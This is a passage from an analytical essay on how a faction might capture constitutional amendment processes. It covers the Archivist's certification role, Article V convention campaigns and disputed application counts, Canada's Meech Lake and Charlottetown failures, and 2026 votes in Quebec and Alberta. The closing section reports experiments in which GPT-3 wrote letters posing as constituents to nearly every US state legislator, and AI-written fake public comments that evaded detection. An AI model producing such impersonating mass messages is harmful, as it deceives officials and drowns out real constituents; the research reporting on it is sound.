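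The Ninth Circuit's second reason is hard to reconcile with the district court's ruling in the Archivist case. The district court held that the states couldn't challenge the refusal to certify because certification has no legal effect, but the Ninth Circuit then treated the lack of certification as a reason why the ERA isn't law. If other courts follow both rulings, an Archivist could hold up a valid amendment and the states that ratified it might have no way to object.

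This matters for capture because the president can dismiss the Archivist and appoint a new one with the Senate's consent. A faction that controlled the presidency could get a friendly Archivist to certify its own amendment on doubtful ratifications, or to refuse to certify one that restrained it. The Archivist couldn't plausibly invent ratifications, because legislatures vote in public. But when the count depends on an unsettled question, such as whether five rescissions are valid, a single appointee can officially decide it in one side's favor, however many legislatures have voted. Clear constitutional rules on deadlines and rescission would leave the Archivist little discretion.

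## State campaigns for a convention to propose amendments

Under Article V, Congress must call a convention to propose amendments once two-thirds of the state legislatures, now 34, have applied for one, but for most of American history no official kept a count of the applications. In Federalist 85, Alexander Hamilton called the article's wording "peremptory" and said it left Congress no discretion. But Congress receives the applications and judges whether there are enough. It has never found that there were enough, according to a bill summary from the Arizona House of Representatives.

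This route suits anyone who can win over state legislatures but not Congress. A legislature passes a resolution asking for a convention, usually on a named subject, and sends it to Congress.

### Three drives that came close

By 1911, 29 legislatures had applied for a convention to propose the direct election of US senators, two short of the 31 then required. State legislatures still chose senators, and the Senate had long resisted the change. Congress proposed the Seventeenth Amendment itself in 1912, probably in part because of the prospect of a convention.

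The next drive began after the Supreme Court ruled in 1964 that both chambers of a state legislature must have districts of roughly equal population. Many state legislators owed their seats to unequal districts. By 1969, 33 legislatures had applied for a convention on the subject, one short of the threshold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Article V Convention to Propose Constitutional Amendments* (2017). The drive faded after its leader, Senator Everett Dirksen, died that year.

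The third drive sought an amendment requiring the federal government to balance its budget. It gained 32 applications between 1975 and 1983, then stalled as opposition grew. Between 1988 and 2010, 17 legislatures withdrew their applications, though some later reapplied.

### Today's campaigns

| Campaign | Subject of the convention | States, late 2026 | Latest changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced Budget Amendment Task Force | A balanced federal budget | 28 | South Carolina joined in January 2026 |
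| Convention of States | Federal spending, federal power and terms of office | 20 | Kansas joined in February 2026 |
| U.S. Term Limits | Terms of members of Congress | 14 | Kansas and Arizona joined in 2026 |
| Wolf-PAC | Money in elections | 2 | California withdrew in September 2025 |

The figures update the June 2025 tally in Guldenschuh (2025), *Article V Convention Legislative Progress Report*, with later changes. Guldenschuh is a lawyer who has worked for two of the campaigns. His *Article V Convention Legislative Progress Report* (2023) already put the budget campaign at 27 states and Convention of States at 19, so neither made a net gain for more than two years. The Washington Examiner's *The Convention of States hits 20. Here’s what happens at 34* confirms the new total for Convention of States, and Unleash Prosperity's *Term Limits on Congress Take a Leap Forward* lists Arizona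 as the fourteenth term-limits state.

The campaigns give legislators standard texts to adopt. The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 1604* (2026), which passed with the Convention of States text, asks for amendments that "limit the power and jurisdiction of the federal government", impose fiscal restraints and limit the terms of federal officials. The application stays in force until two-thirds of the legislatures have applied on the same subject. The budget text in the South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 3007* (2024) is narrower and would bar Congress from spending more in a year than it expects to collect, except in a national emergency.

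Wolf-PAC, founded by the online commentator Cenk Uygur, wants a convention to reverse *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that freed corporations to spend on elections. In 2017 it claimed that five states had asked for one. *Testimony in Support of H 7702* (Marion, 2026) reports that Rhode Island, one of the last two states whose requests still stood, was considering withdrawing its request in April 2026. Other opponents of the decision have stopped asking for a convention. American Promise's *Half of U.S. States Now on Record Urging Congress to Propose Amendment* reports that 25 states have asked Congress to propose an amendment itself, but those requests don't count towards the 34 needed to call a convention.

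The campaigns' funding is hard to trace because American law lets most nonprofit groups keep their donors' names private. Common Cause, a liberal group that opposes a convention, blames "secretive, well-funded special interest groups". Some links between the campaigns are public. Howie Rich, a longtime backer of libertarian causes, runs U.S. Term Limits. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose model bills many states have copied, supplies a model application for a budget convention. Guldenschuh led the Convention of States effort in Georgia in 2014 and then became special counsel to the budget task force.

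### How Kansas joined two campaigns

Kansas voters amended their state constitution in 1974 to require a two-thirds vote in each chamber for any convention application. That rule has stopped the Convention of States resolution at least four times since 2016. In one attempt, the House voted 76 to 43 in favour, eight votes short of the required 84, according to the Sunflower State Journal's *Convention of states fails in the Kansas House*.

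In 2023 two legislators sued their own chambers' leaders for enforcing the rule. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas declared it void in its *Memorandum and Order* (2025). The judge relied on *Hawke v. Smith*, the case about Ohio's referendum on Prohibition, and reasoned that "legislatures" must mean the same thing for applications as for ratifications. The power to apply comes from the federal Constitution, so a state's constitution can't restrict it. A legislature may still set a higher threshold for itself.

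Within four months of the ruling, Kansas had applied for a convention. The House passed the Convention of States resolution by 80 to 42 (Sunflower State Journal, *Convention of states bill clears Legislature following key court ruling*), and the term-limits resolution got 78 votes (FastDemocracy, *HCR 5022*, 2026). Both would have failed under the old rule. If other courts follow this reasoning, a state's voters can't make it any harder for a faction to win over their legislature at either stage of an amendment.

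Even friendly legislatures do not always apply for a convention. The Idaho Legislature's *House Concurrent Resolution 25* (2026), an application for one, passed the House by 36 votes to 34 in February but went no further than a Senate committee.

### States that withdrew

Democratic legislatures have been withdrawing their applications for a convention, while Republican ones have been submitting them. Washington, Connecticut, California and Massachusetts rescinded all their outstanding applications in 2025. California had seven, the earliest from 1911. One, a call for a convention on gun control that Governor Gavin Newsom had championed, was only two years old. CalMatters reports that 15 Democratic senators who had supported holding a convention voted to withdraw. The Assembly agreed by 68 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SJR1* (2025).

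Massachusetts legislators were mainly afraid of how others might count their old resolutions calling for a convention. *Legislature Votes to Protect Integrity of the U.S. Constitution* (2025), an announcement from House Speaker Ron Mariano, mentions a 1977 application for a convention to ban abortion and warns of a conservative effort to add up all the active resolutions.

Groups on the far right helped. Camp Constitution's *CALIFORNIA RESCINDED \\\WOO-H00///* (2025) thanks "our liberal allies" and lists 16 states with no application in force. Fifteen had withdrawn theirs, and Hawaii had never applied. Massachusetts became the 17th, which left 33 states with an application on any subject. An application from Idaho would have brought the number back to 34.

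### Why the counts range from 28 to 49

Hanke and Walker (2026), in *It is time for a state to take Congress to court*, say that Congress should have called a budget convention decades ago. Steve Hanke is an economist, and David Walker once headed the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. By their count, 39 states had active applications in 1979, but only 30 of those applications asked for a convention on federal finances. The other nine were plenary applications, which ask for a convention without naming a subject.

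The National Federalism Commission's *Congressional Article V Memorial Analysis Explanation Document* (2025) supports their claim. The commission, which describes itself as an agency of the states, counted each state once and stopped counting applications on the day they lapsed or were withdrawn. It found that at least 34 applications were in force from February 1979 to March 2004 and again from April 2016 to August 2017. It concedes that scholars disagree about which applications can be added together, and that a court may have to decide.

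Robert Natelson, who also favours a convention, got a lower number in *Counting to Two Thirds* (2018). He rejects adding together applications on different subjects. If twelve legislatures want a convention on term limits, twelve on the budget and twelve on campaign finance, it doesn't follow that 36 want a convention on any one of these. He points out that by 1911, 29 states had applied for a convention on electing senators, and others had applied for one on banning polygamy. Together they made 32 different states, one more than the 31 required, but there is no evidence that anyone thought Congress had to call a convention.

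Natelson does accept adding plenary applications to budget ones, reasoning that a convention on any subject could discuss the budget. In 2018 that gave him 27 states with budget applications and six with only plenary ones, one short of the 34 required. Some of the plenary applications may not show that a state wants amendments. In 1861, on the eve of the Civil War, Illinois agreed to join any other state's application while declaring that its people "do not desire any change" in the Constitution.

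Five of the six states whose plenary applications Natelson counted, including Illinois, have since withdrawn them, leaving only Kentucky's. Natelson also excludes Mississippi, because its budget application dictates the amendment's wording and so leaves a convention nothing to decide. His method therefore gives a total of 28 today. The same objection helped reduce 19 budget applications to 15 or 16 in an earlier count for the Tenth Amendment Center.

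The wording of new applications also affects the totals. Under South Carolina's application, Congress is to act only when two-thirds of the states have applied for "substantially" the same purpose, which seems to rule out counting it with plenary applications. Under ALEC's model text, quoted in ALEC Exposed's *Article V Application for a Federal Fiscal Responsibility Amendments Convention*, Congress is to count the application with plenary applications and with those on several subjects. The New American, the magazine of the anti-convention John Birch Society, complains that campaigners spent decades assuring legislators that only applications on the same subject would count.

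The age of an application matters because many budget applications date from the 1970s and 1980s. Some commentators would let an application lapse after seven years, and others after two to four. Natelson replies that legislative acts normally last until they are repealed, and that the Twenty-Seventh Amendment relied on ratifications two centuries old. He adds that if Congress could set the time limit, it could close a route meant to bypass it. His argument is sound as a reading of the text, but it means that legislators who left office forty years ago can help call a convention that their successors have never considered.

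How withdrawn applications are treated makes the biggest difference. Hanke and Walker leave them out of each year's total, but they argue that Congress's duty to call a convention begins on the day the number reaches 34 and that later withdrawals don't end it. Friends of the Article V Convention, an advocacy group, counts every application ever made, on any subject, and denies that states can withdraw them.

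| Which applications count | States |
|---|---|
| Budget applications in force, late 2026 | 28 |
| The same without Mississippi's, plus Kentucky's plenary one | 28 |
| All applications in force on any subject, November 2025 | 33 |
| Budget and plenary applications in force in 1979 | 39 |
| Every application since 1789, including withdrawn ones | 49 |

After the Massachusetts vote, the applications in force no longer came from 34 states, even when applications on different subjects were counted together. The case for an immediate convention therefore depends on the claim that the states reached 34 in the past and that Congress is still obliged to call a convention.

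### The plan to sue Congress

Walker's allies have prepared a lawsuit to enforce that claim. PBS Wisconsin describes a draft complaint from the firm of Charles Cooper, a prominent conservative lawyer. Emails show that Walker's group and ALEC's chief executive met with the Utah attorney general's office in 2023 and planned to approach Texas's attorney general. In March 2025 Walker hoped states would announce a suit within two months, according to Wisconsin Watch (2025). In October 2026 he and Hanke were still calling for an attorney general to bring one.

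Private plaintiffs have sued to make Congress call a convention, but no court has ever ordered one. A federal prisoner's suit failed in 2015 (The Washington Times, 2015). In 2022, a Texas legislator and a former candidate for Congress asked a federal court to make Congress call a convention within sixty days (Gomez, 2022).

Hanke and Walker argue that a state would have standing to sue and that calling a convention is a clerical duty, so judges wouldn't be interfering in a political question. The Kansas ruling slightly supports their argument, because the judge was willing to interpret Article V's rules on applications. But he added that what Congress does with an application "is up to Congress to decide". *Coleman v. Miller* also left the timing of ratifications to Congress. Even a sympathetic court would have to decide how to combine applications on different subjects, how long applications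 last and whether withdrawals matter, and then find a way to enforce its order against a legislature.

Some state legislators would hold a convention even if Congress didn't call one. The South Carolina General Assembly's *S. 1164* (2026), a proposal still in committee in May, states that the threshold for a convention was reached in 1979. If Congress doesn't act, the host state would announce the time and place, and the proposal offers Charleston as the site. The same legislature had submitted a new budget application three months earlier, which would have been unnecessary if Congress had been required to call a convention since 1979.

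A successful lawsuit would save a faction attempting capture a lot of effort, because the faction would need the votes of five justices instead of new applications from several legislatures.

### The fear of a runaway convention

Opponents worry that a convention called for one purpose could rewrite the whole Constitution. Article V doesn't specify who chooses the delegates, how they vote or whether anyone can limit their agenda. The Philadelphia convention of 1787 met to revise the Articles of Confederation, but it replaced them and reduced the number of states needed for ratification. Hansen (2026), in *Rhode Island Rescission Hearing Thursday 4 pm*, fears that a new convention would also reduce that number, perhaps to 26. She writes for Eagle Forum, the group Phyllis Schlafly founded.

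Supporters answer that the states would control their delegates. By its terms, South Carolina's budget application becomes void if anyone uses it to change the Bill of Rights, and the legislature can recall delegates who disobey. Sixteen states had passed laws on choosing delegates by June 2025. BillTrack50's *Article V convention of the states compact* (2026) describes a 2026 bill that would commit participating states to one vote each and a closed agenda. These measures are useful, but nobody knows whether a court would enforce them once a convention had started. The delegates might carry on even if South Carolina's application became void halfway through.

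Hanke and Walker say a convention would stick to the budget because a majority of the states would decide its scope, and most states have applied for a convention on that subject alone. But a majority could presumably widen the scope too. With one vote per state, the 26 least populous states would be a majority, with about 18% of the population in the 2020 census. Under the rules that South Carolina's 2026 proposal recommends, a majority of the states attending is a quorum and a majority of those voting decides, so if fifty delegations came but only 26 were present for a vote, 14 could propose an amendment.

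A convention can only propose amendments, so thirteen states can still block anything the delegates produce. A convention could lawfully lower the bar for ratification only if 38 states first agreed. The founders ignored the Articles of Confederation's unanimity rule in 1787, so these legal limits aren't a guarantee, but delegates who tried this today would need officials and the public to accept a plain breach of the Constitution's text.

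### If one network wins both stages

Ratification is a weaker safeguard if the same legislatures ask for the convention and approve its work. Of the 34 states needed to call a convention, at least 22 would have to be among the 38 needed to ratify. A network that controlled 34 legislatures would need only four more to ratify an amendment.

The vote-buying model used earlier gives a rough estimate of what the convention route would cost a faction. Seventeen states can prevent a convention by not applying, so winning 34 applications against opponents with $1 million costs about 99 × 2 ÷ 17, or $11.6 million. Ratification costs another $15 million. The total is about $27 million, plus whatever the faction spends at the convention, compared with $21 million for an amendment that goes through Congress. But if one deal with each legislator covered both votes, $15 million would pay for both, and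 the convention route would be cheaper than the one through Congress.

The Compact for a Balanced Budget openly tried to merge the stages. By joining a single agreement, a state would apply for a convention, accept the amendment's text and ratify it in advance. Dranias (2014) promoted the plan as a way to propose and ratify an amendment in twelve months. In 2017 the compact had five of the 38 member states it needed. Its fixed text was also a legal weakness, since most scholars doubt that an application for a specifically worded amendment is valid.

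Applying is a much weaker commitment than ratifying. A legislator who votes to apply for a convention takes a popular position on a subject such as the national debt, without having to defend a specific text and with little chance that anything will happen soon. California's Democrats dropped their support for a convention once one looked more likely to happen and more likely to serve their opponents. Fewer legislatures would therefore probably ratify a particular budget amendment than the 28 budget applications suggest, especially if it threatened federal money for their states.

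Party control is a further obstacle. Republicans were likely to control 22 legislatures after the November 2026 elections, twelve short of the number needed to call a convention. But applications can outlast the majorities that passed them. Georgia and Texas are both on the Convention of States list, and Democrats have just won their lower houses. A lower house can refuse ratification by itself, but withdrawing an application normally takes both chambers.

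A faction would do better to campaign for a convention on a subject that appeals to both parties, such as term limits for Congress. If it also controlled a majority of the convention's delegations, it could add a self-serving clause to the popular amendment, and the state legislatures would have to ratify both or neither.

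## Canada's amending formula and the failures of Meech Lake and Charlottetown

Combining several changes in one amendment can help a faction, but it can also cause the amendment to fail. Between 1987 and 1992, Canada's governments agreed on two large packages of constitutional changes, and neither was enacted. The Meech Lake Accord failed because two of the ten provincial legislatures had not approved it by the deadline, and voters rejected the Charlottetown Accord in a referendum. Although neither was an attempt at capture, they are a good test of the blocking view because they show how a near-unanimity rule affects changes that almost every government supports.

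### Five procedures

Until 1982, only the British Parliament could change the main parts of Canada's constitution. Part V of the Constitution Act, 1982 replaced this arrangement with five amending procedures. Quebec's government never agreed to the Act, but it still applies there.

| What the amendment changes | Who must consent |
|---|---|
| Most matters, including the Senate's powers and how senators are chosen | Parliament and seven provincial legislatures, from provinces with half the population |
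| The monarchy, the make-up of the Supreme Court, the amending rules themselves | Parliament and all ten legislatures |
| A provision that applies to only some provinces | Parliament and the legislatures of those provinces |
| The federal government and Parliament, in other respects | Parliament alone |
| A province's own constitution | That province's legislature alone |

The Government of Canada's *Procedure for Amending the Constitution of Canada* calls the first of these the 7/50 formula. The third, set out in the *Canada Act 1982* (1982), lets Parliament and a single province make an amendment that concerns no other province. The Senate can only delay amendments that need provincial consent, because the House of Commons can override it by passing them again after 180 days.

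Under the general rule, a provincial legislature can also dissent from an amendment that takes powers or rights away from the provinces, and the amendment then has no effect in that province. Because seven provinces must consent, at most three can stay out. An objecting province can protect itself without stopping the others, a choice that no American state has. But dissent doesn't protect national institutions such as Parliament and the federal courts, which a faction attempting capture would probably want most.

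Under the general rule, an amendment can't take effect until a year after the first resolution in its favour, unless all ten legislatures have voted by then, and the proposal expires after three years. Amendments that need unanimity have no time limit. Section 46, in Department of Justice Canada's *THE CONSTITUTION ACTS, 1867 to 1982*, lets a legislature revoke its consent at any time before the Governor General proclaims the amendment. Americans still dispute whether states could revoke their ratification of the Equal Rights Amendment.

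### Why the general rule needs Ontario or Quebec

Section 38 of the *Constitution Act, 1982* (Simon Fraser University, 1982) bases the population requirement on the latest general census and counts only the provinces, not the three northern territories. In the 2021 census, the latest with published results, the provinces had 36.9 million people. Ontario had 38.6% of them, Quebec 23.1%, British Columbia 13.6% and Alberta 11.6%. The other six provinces together had 13.2%.

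Ontario and Quebec can block an amendment together, because the other eight provinces have only 38.4% of the population. Neither can block one alone, since the other nine provinces have 61.4% without Ontario and 76.9% without Quebec. Ontario can also block an amendment with British Columbia or, narrowly, with Alberta. Without Ontario and Alberta, the remaining eight provinces are about 50,000 people short of half the population.

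Parliament made the constitution harder to amend in 1996, a few months after Quebecers voted against sovereignty by only about 54,000 votes. During the referendum campaign, Prime Minister Jean Chrétien had promised not to amend the constitution without Quebec's consent, as Justice Minister Allan Rock told the Commons (openparliament.ca, 1995). Department of Justice Canada's *An Act respecting constitutional amendments* (1996) bars ministers from proposing certain amendments unless a majority of the provinces, including Ontario, Quebec and British Columbia, has already consented. According to the Government of Canada's *Act respecting constitutional amendments (regional veto)*, that majority must also include at least two Atlantic provinces and at least two Prairie provinces, each group with at least half of its region's population.

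The law doesn't name Alberta, but no Prairie majority is possible without it because Alberta has 63% of the people in the three Prairie provinces. The law therefore in effect adds vetoes for four provinces to a rule that gives no province a veto. British Columbia got its veto only after protests, since the original bill did not treat it as a separate region.

| Rule | Smallest share of the population that can approve | Smallest share that can block |
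|---|---|---|
| Canada, general rule | 51.8% | 6.5% |
| Canada, general rule with the 1996 law | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Canada, unanimity | 100% | 0.4% |
| United States, ratification by states | 40.4% | 4.4% |

Unlike Article V of the US Constitution, Canada's amending formula has a population requirement that prevents provinces with a minority of the people from making an amendment. The four Atlantic provinces together have 6.5% of Canada's population. New Brunswick and Newfoundland and Labrador have 3.5% between them, and Prince Edward Island has 0.4%.

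The 1996 vetoes come from an ordinary law, so Parliament can repeal them by simple majority. A faction that controlled Parliament could remove them quickly if it was willing to offend the provinces whose consent it still needed. The law also restricts only ministers, so a backbencher or senator could still propose a vetoed amendment. It doesn't apply to amendments that a province can already veto or dissent from.

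### Meech Lake: eleven people agree

Quebec premier Robert Bourassa set five conditions for accepting the 1982 constitution: recognition of Quebec as a "distinct society", a veto over amendments, a role in choosing Supreme Court judges, more control over immigration, and a limit on federal spending in areas of provincial jurisdiction. On 30 April 1987, Prime Minister Brian Mulroney and the ten premiers met at Meech Lake, with no officials at the table, and reached an agreement in nine hours. They settled the legal text in Ottawa on 3 June, after negotiating through the night.

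The parts of the Meech Lake Accord on the Supreme Court and the amending rules needed approval from all ten provinces. On most readings, much of the rest needed only seven. The governments put everything into one resolution, so the whole package needed unanimity under the first procedure and also had to meet the three-year limit under the second. Quebec's legislature approved it on 23 June 1987, which gave the others until 23 June 1990.

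By July 1988 eight legislatures had approved the Meech Lake Accord. In Canada, a premier whose party has a majority can normally count on the legislature's support, so an agreement among the prime minister and ten premiers was close to an agreement among all the legislatures they led. This supports the single-target view, because a campaign could have won over nearly all the provincial legislators by persuading those eleven people.

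Elections then changed who those people were. In New Brunswick, Frank McKenna's Liberals won every seat in October 1987 after promising to seek changes to the accord. In Manitoba, a government backbencher voted against his party's budget, forcing an election in April 1988 that produced a minority government under Gary Filmon. Filmon put the accord before the legislature that December but withdrew it within days, after Quebec overrode a Supreme Court ruling to keep its ban on English on outdoor commercial signs. Newfoundland's legislature had already approved the accord when Clyde Wells won the April 1989 election, and it revoked that approval a year later.

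Mulroney called the premiers to Ottawa in June 1990, less than three weeks before the deadline, and kept them there for a week. He had planned the timing as a gamble and later boasted about it to a newspaper. McKenna gave way, and New Brunswick approved the accord on 15 June. Wells promised only to put the accord to a vote. Filmon and Manitoba's two opposition leaders agreed to support it.

Manitoba's rules required notice before the government could introduce the motion, and public hearings before a vote. Time was short, so Filmon needed to skip the notice period, which required the consent of every member present. On 12 June Elijah Harper, an Oji-Cree member of the New Democratic Party, refused. He objected that the accord did nothing for Indigenous peoples, who had been left out of the negotiations. He kept refusing until the legislature adjourned on 22 June without a vote. That day the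 federal government suggested that it might find a legal way to give Manitoba more time if Newfoundland approved the accord. Wells saw this as manipulation and adjourned his legislature without a vote too.

### What stopped the accord

Government changed hands in only three provinces between the signing and the deadline, and those three were the ones that resisted the accord. None of the other seven withdrew its consent. The accord would almost certainly have passed in 1987 if the legislatures had voted within weeks, as Mexico's did within days in 2024. The requirement for ten consents mattered because the process was slow enough for voters to replace some of the governments that had given them.

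Unanimity made each of these changes decisive. If each province independently has a 90% chance of approving, the chance that all ten approve is 35%, while the chance that at least seven do is almost 99%. By the deadline, legislatures representing more than 93% of the population had approved Meech Lake, which was enough for every part of it that came under the general rule.

Harper's refusal is the most famous of these obstacles but the least useful as protection against capture. He had no constitutional veto, and all three party leaders in his legislature opposed him. He could block the accord because its sponsors had left no time for the normal procedure. If Filmon had introduced the motion a month earlier, he could have given notice in the ordinary way. A faction with good AI could read the procedural rules of ten legislatures and would be unlikely to make that mistake.

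A faction would find the elections harder to avoid. It could try to finish before they took place, and Canada's one-year minimum wait wouldn't stop it if all ten provincial legislatures had already voted. An amendment to the amending rules, which needs unanimity, has no minimum wait. A longer compulsory delay would probably protect against this better than requiring one more consent.

### Charlottetown: a wider bargain goes to the voters

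The next round of talks tried to correct the faults critics had found in Meech Lake by holding public conferences and bringing the territories and four national Indigenous organizations into the negotiations. In August 1992 all the parties agreed on the Charlottetown Accord. It kept most of Meech Lake and added Indigenous self-government, an elected Senate with six members for each province, a statement of national values, a list of social goals and new limits on federal power.

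Part V doesn't require a referendum. But British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec had passed laws requiring a popular vote on constitutional changes, and Mulroney decided that the whole country should vote. All ten premiers and the three main national parties supported the accord. Polls in August put the yes side far ahead in English-speaking Canada. On 26 October 1992 about 55% of voters rejected it and 45% supported it. (A commonly quoted figure of 54.3% against leaves out Quebec, which ran its own vote.)

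| Province | Yes |
|---|---|
| Prince Edward Island | 73.9% |
| Newfoundland | 63.2% |
| New Brunswick | 61.8% |
| Ontario | 50.1% |
| Nova Scotia | 48.8% |
| Saskatchewan | 44.7% |
| Quebec | 43.3% |
| Alberta | 39.8% |
| Manitoba | 38.4% |
| British Columbia | 31.7% |

The Charlottetown Accord would have failed even without the unanimity requirement, because only four provinces voted yes and the general rule requires seven. It would also have failed under the Swiss and Australian rule, since it won neither a majority of voters nor a majority of provinces. Only Meech Lake is therefore evidence that Canada's formula blocks changes that would pass under a less strict one, though critics of rigid constitutions often mention the two accords together.

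### How a bigger package made more opponents

Each government had signed because the accord gave it something it wanted. The western premiers wanted every province to have the same number of senators, which would cut Quebec from 24 senators to six. In return, Quebec was guaranteed at least a quarter of the seats in the House of Commons, however far its share of the population fell. The guarantee was hard to defend in British Columbia, whose population was growing quickly, as was the loss of senators in Quebec. Many Quebecers also thought the accord gave their province too little power, while Preston Manning's Reform Party told westerners that it gave Quebec too much.

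Premiers can trade one clause for another, but voters can only accept or reject the whole package. Suppose a package has five parts, and 15% of voters dislike each part enough to reject the whole package over it. Any one part alone would win 85% of the vote. If objections to the five parts are independent, the package wins only 44% (0.85 to the fifth power). If the same people object to every part, it still wins 85%. Adding clauses therefore loses the most votes when they offend different people, as they did in 1992.

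The defeat had causes besides bundling. Canada was in a recession and Mulroney was extremely unpopular, so some people may have voted against him rather than the accord. Nobody knows whether voters would have approved the parts separately, and Quebec's government would hardly have risked a separate vote on Senate reform.

Packaging amendments together helps a faction attempting capture win over governments, but it is risky in a referendum. Adding a self-serving clause to a popular amendment works best when voters don't notice or care about it. In 1992 voters had two months to study the Charlottetown text, while former prime minister Pierre Trudeau and two separatist parties pointed out its faults from opposing sides.

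### Were the accords rightly stopped?

Critics of the accords see both as deals among politicians that the public was right to stop. The first ministers wrote Meech Lake in private and told their legislatures they could not change the text. Only Quebec held public hearings before the legal text was final. Harper spoke for people whom none of the eleven governments had represented. On this reading, the extra consents gave someone outside the original agreement a chance to object, as Madison hoped a second chamber would.

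On the opposite reading, a formula meant to protect the constitution blocked a reasonable settlement and helped put the federation at risk. Support for Quebec's independence rose sharply after Meech Lake failed, and the sovereignty side lost the 1995 referendum by only 1.2 percentage points. Quebec has still not endorsed the 1982 constitution.

Both readings leave out two things that matter for capture. First, Meech Lake would have required the prime minister to choose senators and Supreme Court judges from lists supplied by the provinces. Its failure left the prime minister free to make those choices without any legislature's approval, which would benefit a faction that won a single federal election. The demanding rule therefore preserved an easy way to gain power, as the blocking view predicts. Second, the accord would have extended the unanimity rule to more subjects, including Senate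 reform, so its defeat kept the constitution easier to amend.

The second reading is more convincing for Meech Lake, because legislatures representing nearly all Canadians had accepted the accord before it failed on a missed deadline. The first is more convincing for Charlottetown, which voters in most provinces rejected.

### Changes that needed fewer consents

The general rule has produced only one amendment, in 1983, on Aboriginal rights. Since Charlottetown, governments have mostly used procedures that need fewer consents. New Brunswick and Parliament wrote the equality of the province's English- and French-speaking communities into the constitution in 1993, which was close to what McKenna had demanded from Meech Lake. Newfoundland and Parliament used the same procedure to end the province's church-run school system in 1998.

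Quebec got weaker versions of several of Bourassa's conditions without a constitutional amendment. A 1991 agreement with the federal government gave the province more control over immigration. A 1995 House of Commons resolution recognized Quebec as a distinct society, and the 1996 law gave it a form of veto. Randy White, a Reform member, complained in a speech recorded on openparliament.ca that voters had already refused such changes and the government was "right back at it again". In 2022 Quebec's legislature went further and, acting alone, added clauses to the Constitution Act, 1867 declaring that Quebecers form a nation, though the clauses' legal force is uncertain. Because a later government can cancel most of these measures more easily than an amendment, they are a poorer settlement for Quebec, but a faction could also gain less by the same means.

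The courts have blocked some attempts to bypass the formula. Prime Minister Stephen Harper's government wanted Parliament alone to set fixed terms for senators and create elections to advise the prime minister on whom to appoint. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that both plans needed the consent of seven provinces with at least half the population, because they would change the Senate's basic character. Abolishing the Senate would need the consent of all ten, since the Senate is part of the amending procedure. Two years later Harper's successor, Justin Trudeau, set up an independent board to recommend senators, which required no amendment because he remained free to ignore its advice. The ruling shows that an independent court can prevent a government from bypassing the provinces, but the court would give less protection once a faction had chosen most of its judges.

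### Quebec and Alberta in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Quebec's justice minister, Simon Jolin-Barrette, introduced a bill to give the province a written constitution. The government intended to pass it by simple majority in one legislature. Premier François Legault then resigned, and Christine Fréchette formed a new government in April 2026 (Arbour, Bélanger and colleagues, *Coups d'œil parlementaires*, 2026). The Liberals and Québec solidaire held the bill up in committee, and on 11 June, with the session about to end, Jolin-Barrette abandoned it (L'Écho de Laval, *Jolin-Barrette fait une croix sur sa constitution*, 2026). Other bills did pass in those last days (The Canadian Press, *Quebec adopts domestic violence law; constitution project fails to move forward*, 2026). A change of leader, determined opponents and a deadline had again stopped a constitutional change, this time in a single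 legislature. But Fréchette's government could have cut off debate and chose not to, so the obstacle was much weaker than another province's refusal.

Alberta asked its voters ten questions on 19 October 2026. Four of them sought a mandate to work with other provinces on changing the constitution (Farrell, 2026, *Albertans split in early returns on remaining 9 referendum questions*). The provincial government campaigned for a yes to the first nine questions, including those four (CTV News, 2026, *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation. Live updates*). All four lost, with 47% voting to abolish the Senate, 45% for provincial selection of senior judges, 44% for giving provincial laws priority over federal ones, and 42% for a right to leave federal programmes with full funding. The five questions on immigration and voter identification passed.

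The tenth question asked whether Alberta should stay in Canada or begin the process for a binding vote on separation. Staying received 1,556,316 votes (74.9%), and beginning the process received 520,233 (25.1%) (Lavallee-Koenig 2026, *Alberta referendum official results*). Turnout was 70.4% (Elections Alberta 2026, *Referendum Official Results*). Premier Danielle Smith then ruled out another referendum on the subject (White 2026, *Smith rules out another referendum*).

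The Alberta vote is evidence against bundling as a general explanation for constitutional defeats, because voters answered each question separately and still rejected all four changes. Polls before the vote had found more Albertans for abolishing the Senate than against it, with about a fifth undecided. A yes vote would have changed little by itself. In 2021 Albertans voted 62% to 38% to remove from the constitution the principle of equalization payments, which support poorer provinces. The principle is still there because Alberta can't remove it without the agreement of Parliament and at least six other provinces.

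## Whether AI lowers the cost of influencing every body at once

Alberta's government campaigned for four constitutional changes in its own province and lost all four votes. A faction trying to win over 38 American state legislatures would meet that kind of resistance many times. The view that many legislatures amount to a single target holds only if AI lets a faction win each further one with little extra effort. Most of the experiments measure something narrower, such as whether a letter gets a reply or whether a conversation changes a stranger's opinion.

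### Letters that legislators answer

Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a 2020 experiment in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI could pass for constituents in every state at once. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on these letters and had it write new ones. A program then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators, nearly all those in the country.

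Legislators answered the AI's letters only about two percentage points less often than the students'. The difference was not significant on gun control, health care or education, and was about four points on the other three subjects.

Two academics could therefore reach almost every state legislator in the country six years ago, using a model that is primitive by today's standards. But replying is a courtesy, and the experiment did not test whether any email changed a vote. Each legislator got only four or five emails, so the results don't show how an office would treat thousands.

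Some legislators noticed something wrong. One letter came from "Rebecca Johnson", who called herself a single father. Other recipients noticed that the usual local details were missing, and a few had so few constituents that an unfamiliar name made them suspicious. Current models would seldom contradict themselves about the sender's gender, and a faction could look up local details. Names are harder to fake in New Hampshire's tiny house districts than in a California senate district.

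Public agencies have already received fake comments in bulk. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. According to Brookings, an organized campaign against the rule generated more than 8 million comments, and one college student who supported the rule generated 7 million. Investigators found the fakes easily because only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique. Language models remove that clue because they can word each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used one to write 1,001 distinct comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid health programme. His comments made up more than half of those the federal website received, and people who later tried to tell them from real ones did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency and withdrew them.

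Kreps and Kriner expect officials to respond by trusting written messages less. Letters used to show that somebody cared enough to take the time to write. If legislators know that a program can produce thousands of them, they will probably rely more on polls, town meetings and people they know. A faction would then gain little from its letters, but real constituents would also find it harder to be heard.

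### How far one conversation moves a voter

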